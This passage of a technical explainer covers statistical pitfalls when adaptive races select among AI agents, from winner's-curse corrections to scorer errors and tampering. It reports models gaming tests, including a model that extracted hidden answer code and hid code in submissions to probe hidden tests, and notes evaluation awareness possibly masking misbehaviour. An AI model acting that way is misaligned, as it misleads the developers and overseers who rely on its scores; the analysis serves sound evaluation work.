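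Adaptive sampling makes each fixed option's score too low, and the simulations measured this bias. They didn't test how well the method corrects the score of whichever option wins.

### Estimates from "drop-the-loser" trials

The same problem arises in clinical trials when researchers test several treatments, keep the best one and test it again on new patients. The second-stage average is unbiased, but it ignores the first-stage data. In 1989, Cohen and Sackrowitz found an unbiased estimate that uses data from both stages. According to *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances*, it has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimates.

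They start with the winner's average over both stages, z, and ask how its good results could have been divided between the stages. Some divisions are impossible, because the winner would have scored too low in the first stage to survive. Averaging the second-stage score over the remaining divisions gives

estimate = z − τ·φ(w)/Φ(w),

where

τ = s₂²/√(s₁² + s₂²) and w = (z − r)·√(s₁² + s₂²)/s₁².

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the winner's first-stage and second-stage averages, r is the runner-up's first-stage score, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.

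Suppose two agents get 100 runs each, and the leader then gets another 100. The leader passes 74 of its first 100 runs and 70 of its second 100, so its pooled score is 72%. If the runner-up passed 70, the formula lowers the leader's score to 70.5%. If the runner-up passed 60, the leader's score stays at 72.0%, because the leader would almost certainly have advanced without a lucky first round.

*Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) extended this to trials that drop treatments in several stages. One simulation started with three equally good treatments, dropped one after each of the first two stages and tested the last one alone. Each remaining treatment had 100 patients in the first stage, 50 in the second and 25 in the third.

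| Estimate of the winner's effect | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all stages | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Multistage unbiased estimate | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Version with a small remaining bias | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Final stage alone | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The unbiased estimate is much more precise than an estimate from the final stage alone, but the plain average still tends to be closest to the truth. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* calls this a general drawback of methods that aim to remove bias. But the plain average does worse as the number of treatments grows, and its ordinary confidence interval becomes misleading. In another of Bowden and Glimm's simulations, with eight equally good treatments, the entire 95% interval was above the true effect in 13% of trials instead of the intended 2.5%.

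These estimates need a final stage that tests only the winner. Successive halving doesn't have one, because its last round helps to decide between the two finalists. The 400 held-back runs can serve as the final stage, but the multistage estimate would then gain little over using those runs alone. It takes the winner's results in the middle rounds as given, so it effectively uses only the first round and the held-back runs. The first round adds just 83 runs for the winner, so even after a clear win the interval would shrink only from 4.5 to about 4.1 points either way.

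The developer can do better by applying the two-stage formula to both the 400 fresh runs and the last round of the race, where each finalist gets 333 runs. The formula then treats the results of earlier rounds as fixed, and r becomes the last-round pass rate at which the winner would only have tied with the runner-up. The interval would be about 3.3 points either way after a clear win, but it could be nearly as wide as with fresh runs alone if the win was very close.

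| Reported score in the eight-agent example | Runs in the race | Chance of naming Agent 1 | 95% interval, either way | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled race score, ordinary interval | 2,400 | 97.5% | 3.4 points, ignoring selection | 0.1–0.2 points too high |
| Pooled race score, interval for all eight agents | 2,400 | 97.5% | 4.7 points | 0.1–0.2 points too high |
| Fresh runs alone | 2,000 | 96% | 4.5 points | None |
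| Last race round combined with fresh runs | 2,000 | 96% | 3.3 to 4.5 points | None |

The formulas assume that averages are normally distributed with known variances and that the agents' results are independent. The first assumption is reasonable for pass rates after hundreds of runs, but the second fails when agents are tested on the same tasks. Bowden and Glimm's method also requires equal numbers of patients per treatment in each stage. *Unbiased estimation in seamless phase II/III trials with unequal treatment effect variances* (Robertson, Prevost and Bowden, 2016) removes the need for equal precision in two-stage trials and covers every treatment that continues to the second stage, not just the best one.

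The developer must also retest the winner whatever the race shows. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping* points out that the estimate of Cohen and Sackrowitz becomes biased if researchers may end the trial after a disappointing first stage. The same bias would arise if a developer cancelled the retest whenever the winner's score looked too low. In the tests that continue, a score calculated only from the retest's fresh runs would still be unbiased.

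### What to state in the report

Readers can't judge a winner's score without knowing how the developer obtained it. Two agents may both have a reported pass rate of 70%, one from 400 fresh runs and the other from a test that stopped as soon as the agent reached 70%. The 2022 review by Robertson and colleagues cites guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which recommends reporting estimates that reduce or remove the bias in adaptive trials. For AI agents, the developer should at least give enough detail for readers to work out whether the bias raises or lowers the score.

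The report should first state the allocation rule and the number of agents that entered the race. For the eight-agent example, the developer could state that successive halving divided 2,000 runs equally among three rounds, ranked the agents by their pooled pass rates and gave all survivors the same tasks in random order. If the developer had already discarded 40 prompts in informal trials, the report should mention them, because discarding them was also a form of selection.

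Second, the developer should report the stopping rule, including whether the number of runs was fixed in advance and, if not, what ended the test. Ending the test because one agent has just taken the lead inflates that agent's score, while running out of money at a planned limit does no harm.

The report should also give each agent's number of runs and say whether the final score is a pooled race score, a corrected score or the result of fresh runs. If it comes from fresh runs, the report should say whether they used new tasks or repeated old ones. It should also explain how the interval was calculated, since the same 700 runs can give either 3.4 or 4.7 points. Publishing the result of every run, in order, would let others apply a different correction later.

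Finally, the report should label the dropped agents' scores as by-products of the selection. An agent dropped after the first round has a score from 83 runs, which is uncertain by about 11 points either way and tends to be too low. An agent dropped in the final has a score from 583 runs, with a different bias. Readers shouldn't use these scores to rank the agents or copy them into a leaderboard beside scores from complete tests. Anyone who later needs a dropped agent's pass rate should test that agent again on new tasks.

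## When does an adaptive test select the wrong agent?

In the eight-agent example, successive halving picks the wrong agent in about 2.5% of tests because of bad luck. A larger budget reduces this risk, even for a near-tie, but may cost too much. Some mistakes have other causes, such as a biased scorer, that more runs don't remove. Suppose the scorer is too lenient with Agent 2 and records a pass rate of 71% instead of 65%. If Agents 1 and 2 reach the final and finish with 700 runs each, the developer still picks Agent 1, the better agent, about a third of the time by luck. With 70,000 runs each, the developer picks Agent 2 almost every time.

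### Errors in the scorer

A scorer can pass wrong solutions and fail correct ones. If f is the share of wrong solutions that pass and g is the share of correct solutions that fail, an agent with a true pass rate of p has a recorded pass rate of

p·(1 − g) + (1 − p)·f.

If f and g are the same for every agent, each gap is multiplied by 1 − f − g, and the order stays the same. With f = 10% and g = 5%, the gap between Agents 1 and 2 falls from 5 points to 4.25, and the developer needs almost 40% more runs to separate them. But if the scorer passes more than about 22% of Agent 2's wrong solutions and only 10% of Agent 1's, Agent 2 has the higher recorded rate, and more runs make the test more likely to select the wrong agent.

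Error rates do differ between real agents. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, using the results of stricter tests that another group had written. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2%. For an agent with a score of 78%, a rejection rate of 17.7% implies a true pass rate of about 64%. It also means that the original tests passed almost 40% of the agent's wrong patches. (Both figures assume that the stricter tests are right and that the original ones rejected no correct patches.)

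Allowing for chance, the rejection rate varied between agents by about 2 percentage points, equivalent to about 1.6 points of pass rate. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't exactly tied, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The reversals are therefore not strong evidence that faulty tests had put the agents in the wrong order, since the order of neighbours was already mostly noise.

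The correction had a clearer effect on the leading group. Under the original tests, 23 of the 30 agents were in the top tier, meaning the benchmark couldn't separate them from the leader. Under the stricter tests, only five were. A race that used the original tests could easily select one of the 18 agents that the stricter tests dropped from the top tier.

Pass/fail scoring can also hide the difference that matters. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, but only check whether it meets a threshold. Pass/fail results couldn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one task all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. When every run passes, more runs won't help a developer who wants fast programs find the best agent.

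### When the score is only a proxy

Sometimes the scorer works as intended but measures something other than what the developer wants. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies companies that use records of past requests to decide which model should handle which work. A model may look good in these records because it received easy requests. Running the models on randomly chosen requests removes that bias, but it doesn't correct a bias in the scorer. An automatic judge that scores long answers higher will do so on random requests too.

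Khosravi and Huo tested this on records of video recommendations, with clicks as the score and likes as the real goal. Trusting the raw records yielded 1.76 fewer likes per 1,000 requests than the best choice. Removing the selection bias exactly, while still scoring by clicks, yielded 2.01 fewer. According to Khosravi and Huo, the selection bias had partly cancelled the bias from scoring by clicks, so removing only the first left the second with nothing to offset it. The difference between the two losses is less than two standard errors, so the correction may not have made things worse, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

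They also give a way to check whether a decision is safe despite such errors, which is to lower the selected option's score and raise its rivals' scores as far as the possible errors allow, then choose again. The decision is safe if the same option wins. In a single race, the winner's lead must therefore be at least η, the largest amount by which scorer error could favour one agent over another.

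In the video data, η was typically 12.8 points. If η were that large for the eight agents and they had the example's recorded pass rates, unlimited runs would rule out Agents 4 to 8 but not Agents 2 and 3. At this width, only one of 210 decisions in Khosravi and Huo's benchmark replays was settled. Each of those decisions assigned models to several kinds of work at once, so it could change in more ways than a choice of one winner.

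### Why a race favours an agent that exploits the scorer

An agent can sometimes pass a task without solving it, for example by finding the expected answer in a hidden file. In a race, each false pass helps the agent survive, and survivors get more runs. Suppose Agent 8, with a true pass rate of 30%, exploits the scorer on 60% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Its recorded pass rate is then 72%, the highest of any agent. It gets 300 runs under uniform allocation, but under successive halving it probably reaches the final and gets 700, while honest agents are eliminated. In a final against Agent 1, it wins about 80% of the time, and a budget ten times larger raises that to more than 99%.

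Bad luck usually leads successive halving to an agent close to the best. Here the developer ends up with the worst of the eight.

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter (METR, 2026). METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, estimated Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

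| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would have had by far the highest estimate of the three, so the winner would depend on the scoring rule.

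Discarding the runs suspected of cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If an agent cheats mainly on hard tasks, the runs that remain over-represent easy ones. Counting cheating as failure is safer for selection, although it may underestimate an agent that could have solved the task honestly.

In a race, the developer has to apply the rule before each cut, because correcting the finalists' scores afterwards doesn't bring back an honest agent that was dropped after 100 runs. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so two agents built on the same model may need separate checks.

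### Which guarantees survive tampering?

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2020) analyses best-arm identification when an opponent can alter a limited number of results. The opponent sees the results first but doesn't know which agent the tester will run next. If the altered share of results is more than twice the gap between the top two agents, no method can reliably find the best agent. For Agents 1 and 2, that limit is 10%.

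Successive halving can fail with much less tampering because its schedule is predictable. Changing 25 of Agent 1's first 100 results from passes to failures, only about 1% of the 2,400 runs, would usually eliminate it in the first round. Zhong and colleagues therefore pick a surviving agent at random for each run. An opponent targeting Agent 1 then has to alter results without knowing whether Agent 1 is about to run, and wastes most of the effort.

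If there are K agents and the opponent alters C of T results, the randomized version selects an agent within 8·C·log₂K/T of the best (with log₂K rounded up). The probability of missing this target falls exponentially as T grows. With 1,000 agents and a smallest gap of 5 points, the randomized version can still find the best agent when just under 0.06% of results are altered, while ordinary halving can fail at about 0.001%. With eight agents, the limits are 0.2% for the randomized version and 0.4% for ordinary halving, so the theorems don't show that randomization helps there. The bound on the error probability is also far above 1 at 2,400 runs, so it is uninformative at that budget.

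Random order is still a sensible precaution against outside disturbances. If the developer runs each agent's first 100 tasks as a block, an hour of server trouble may hit only Agent 1. In random order, the trouble affects all the agents about equally. Random order doesn't help against an agent that exploits the scorer, because the false passes come from that agent's own runs, whatever the order.

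*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) gives fixed-confidence algorithms that can find the best option when a fraction of the results is corrupt. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018), in *Best of both worlds*, studied the case where an opponent controls all the results. They found this problem so hard that a very conservative strategy is nearly optimal. They also proved that no method can have the best possible error rate both in this case and with ordinary random results. A developer who wants strong protection against tampering therefore has to accept a smaller reduction in testing from a race.

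*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (2019) models arms that inflate their results to get as many pulls as possible. *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that UCB and similar algorithms resist this inflation if each arm's total manipulation grows more slowly than the length of the test. An agent that exploits the scorer on 5% of its tasks doesn't meet this condition, because its false passes grow in proportion to its runs.

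Li and Zhong study arms that misreport their features, like job applicants who exaggerate their experience. Some algorithms use reported features to predict scores and decide which arms to test. Weak arms can coordinate false reports that make testing the best arm appear uninformative, so the algorithm never tests it. A developer who uses vendors' descriptions to decide which agents to test faces a similar risk. MESHA gives all remaining arms the same number of runs and eliminates those whose reports don't fit their results. But Li and Zhong assume that the test results are genuine, so MESHA doesn't protect against a faulty or exploited scorer.

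| Fault | What the developer can still rely on |
|---|---|
| The scorer makes the same errors for every agent | The order is right, but smaller gaps require more runs |
| Scorer errors differ between agents by at most η | The agent with the highest recorded rate is truly at most η below the best |
| Outside interference changes a few results | With random order and a large budget, the selected agent is near the best |
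| Agents misreport their features, but results are genuine | MESHA finds a near-best agent if the budget is large and no agent can gain by changing its reports alone |
| An agent exploits the scorer on a fixed share of tasks | The race finds the highest recorded rate, with no guarantee about the true one |

### Agents that change during the test

An adaptive test can select the wrong agent when a provider updates a model during the race. Suppose one finalist passes 65% of its first 300 runs and, after an update, 75% of its last 400. Its pooled score is 70.7%, so a rival that passes 72% throughout would win, although the updated agent is now better. An agent eliminated before the update is not retested, so any improvement is missed. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that changing arms have received less attention in best-arm identification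 than in research on maximising rewards.

The simplest protection is to use a fixed model version. If the provider doesn't offer one, the developer can rerun one agent on the same 100 tasks in each round, at about $184 per check. With the run noise of 0.07 from the earlier example, the standard error of the change is 3.7 points, so a 10-point change would probably stand out but a 3-point change wouldn't.

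Agents that keep notes can also improve with each run. In *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023) assume that every run helps, but by less and less. The best agent then depends on the budget, because a slow learner may overtake a fast starter only after hundreds of runs. Mussi and colleagues define the best agent as the one that would have the highest pass rate if it got the whole budget.

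Mussi and colleagues built versions of UCB-E and successive rejects that estimate each agent's final pass rate from its recent runs. A low estimate assumes that the agent stops improving, and a high one assumes that it keeps improving at its recent rate. The guarantees for these methods hold only if the budget is large enough, and they prove that this requirement is unavoidable.

The requirement is demanding with pass/fail results. The difference between two consecutive averages of 25 runs has a standard error of about 14 points. Extending that trend over the next 600 runs multiplies the error by 24, which makes the high estimate useless. If the agent will have no memory in normal use, the developer can erase its notes between runs. Otherwise, the developer could treat a whole sequence of tasks, such as 50, as one run, which leaves one-fiftieth as many independent results.

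Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR reported that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This doesn't prove that Sol would have behaved differently outside the test, but METR warned that if later models show much less bad behaviour, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

If an agent passes 75% of tasks in a test and 65% in normal use, more runs of the same test only make the estimate of the 75% more precise. A race would then favour whichever agent improves most under observation. The developer needs results from real use, or from tasks that agents can't distinguish from it. With about 200 runs in each setting, the difference has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is just small enough to detect a 10-point drop.

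### Rare, severe failures

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files once in every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in the 100 runs before the first cut is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

The chance of seeing the failure at least once rises to 26% in 300 runs and 50% in 700. A race is therefore more likely than uniform allocation to reveal the failure if the agent reaches the final, but even then half of all tests miss it.

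Seeing the failure may not change the result either. If the deletion counts as one ordinary failure, it lowers the agent's pass rate by only 0.1 points. An agent with this fault and a 70% pass rate will usually beat a safe agent with a 65% pass rate.

A large penalty doesn't solve the problem. If each deletion counts as −100, the faulty agent's true average falls from 0.70 to about 0.60, so the safe agent should win. But in half of the tests the faulty agent has no deletion in 700 runs, and its score stays near 0.70. The penalty also makes the range of possible scores 101 times as wide, so a Hoeffding race would need about 10,000 times as many runs to measure the original gaps between agents as precisely.

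### Remedies and their costs

The developer can set a separate safety threshold that an agent must meet whatever its pass rate. To show with 95% confidence that the winner fails severely in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the developer needs 2,995 new runs without a severe failure. At HAL's average price, these cost about $5,500, more than the whole eight-agent race. An agent that fails severely once in 10,000 runs, well within the limit, would still be rejected in about a quarter of such tests. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 runs without a severe failure, which cost about $550.

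Tasks chosen to provoke the failure can reduce the number of tests needed. If they provoke it ten times as often as normal tasks, about 300 of them provide as much evidence as 3,000 normal ones. However, the developer has to know how much more often they provoke it, and a different kind of failure may not appear on those tasks.

Random retests of dropped agents protect against mistakes caused by early disturbances, model updates and slow learning. After the first cut of successive halving, 1,600 runs remain, and setting aside 5% of them gives each of the four dropped agents 20 more runs. This lowers the chance of ranking Agents 1 and 2 correctly in the final only from 97.7% to 97.5%. But a score from 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 points, so the retests can reveal only a large mistake. They also can't expose an agent that exploits the scorer, because it will do just as well in a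 retest.

To find exploits, someone has to read the records of successful runs, or passes. If 5% of an agent's passes come from exploits that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 60 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking 60 passes from each of the two finalists would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. By then, the test may already have eliminated honest agents, so a smaller check before the first cut is also worthwhile. Reading 20 passes from each of the eight agents would take about 27 hours. It would have a 96% chance of detecting an agent that cheats in 15% of its passes, but only a 64% chance of detecting one that cheats in 5%.

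The developer should also save the output of every run, including those of dropped agents. If an inspection finds a fault in the scorer, the developer can then fix it and rescore all the old outputs without paying for new runs, as researchers did with stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. If the score is a proxy, the developer can instead measure the real goal on a random sample of the finalists' outputs, for example by asking customers whether their problem was solved.

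### Letting a language model choose the next run

A developer might ask a language model to run the test and decide which agents to test further. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, used simulated protein experiments to measure how well five models make this kind of decision. Each model had 60 measurements to find a good protein among 160,000 candidates. It made them in 15 rounds of four, choosing between testing new candidates and retesting old ones. The measurements contained random error, and about 15% failed.

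Karim and Keon compared the models against simple scripted rules. The guessing rule retests its current best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the other measurements to test new candidates similar to it. The model-guided rule uses earlier measurements to predict which new candidates will be good, and spends the last three rounds retesting its top four candidates. The table shows results for artificial data and for GB1, a real protein whose labels Karim and Keon scrambled so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In both, the best possible pick has a value of 8.76.

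| Method | Retests, artificial data | Value of final pick | Retests, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

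On the artificial data, three models retested far too much and one too little, and all five made a worse final pick than either rule did. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average, but its lead over the guessing rule is uncertain.

The models that retested too much had run out of promising new candidates. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten untried candidates each round, their final picks improved by more than 3 units. Giving them a summary of earlier measurements hardly changed how often they retested.

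Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial data. In 78% of those tests, it chose a candidate it had measured only once. Replacing its last round with retests of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong candidate. Longer reasoning didn't prevent the mistake, even when the model used more than 16,000 tokens before a single round.

These results come from protein simulations in which the models had no tools. A shortage of new candidates would matter less in a race between eight agents, because the race starts with a complete list. Trusting a single result would be a bigger problem, because the top agents are closer together relative to the noise. On the artificial data, the best ten candidates differed by at most 0.32 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. The 5-point gap between the top two of the eight agents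 is about 0.11 times the standard deviation of a single pass/fail run.

Until there is better evidence from agent tests, a developer could let a language model propose new prompts or agents and leave the allocation of runs to a fixed rule such as successive halving. The rule takes a few lines of code, and the developer can calculate or simulate its error rate before the test.
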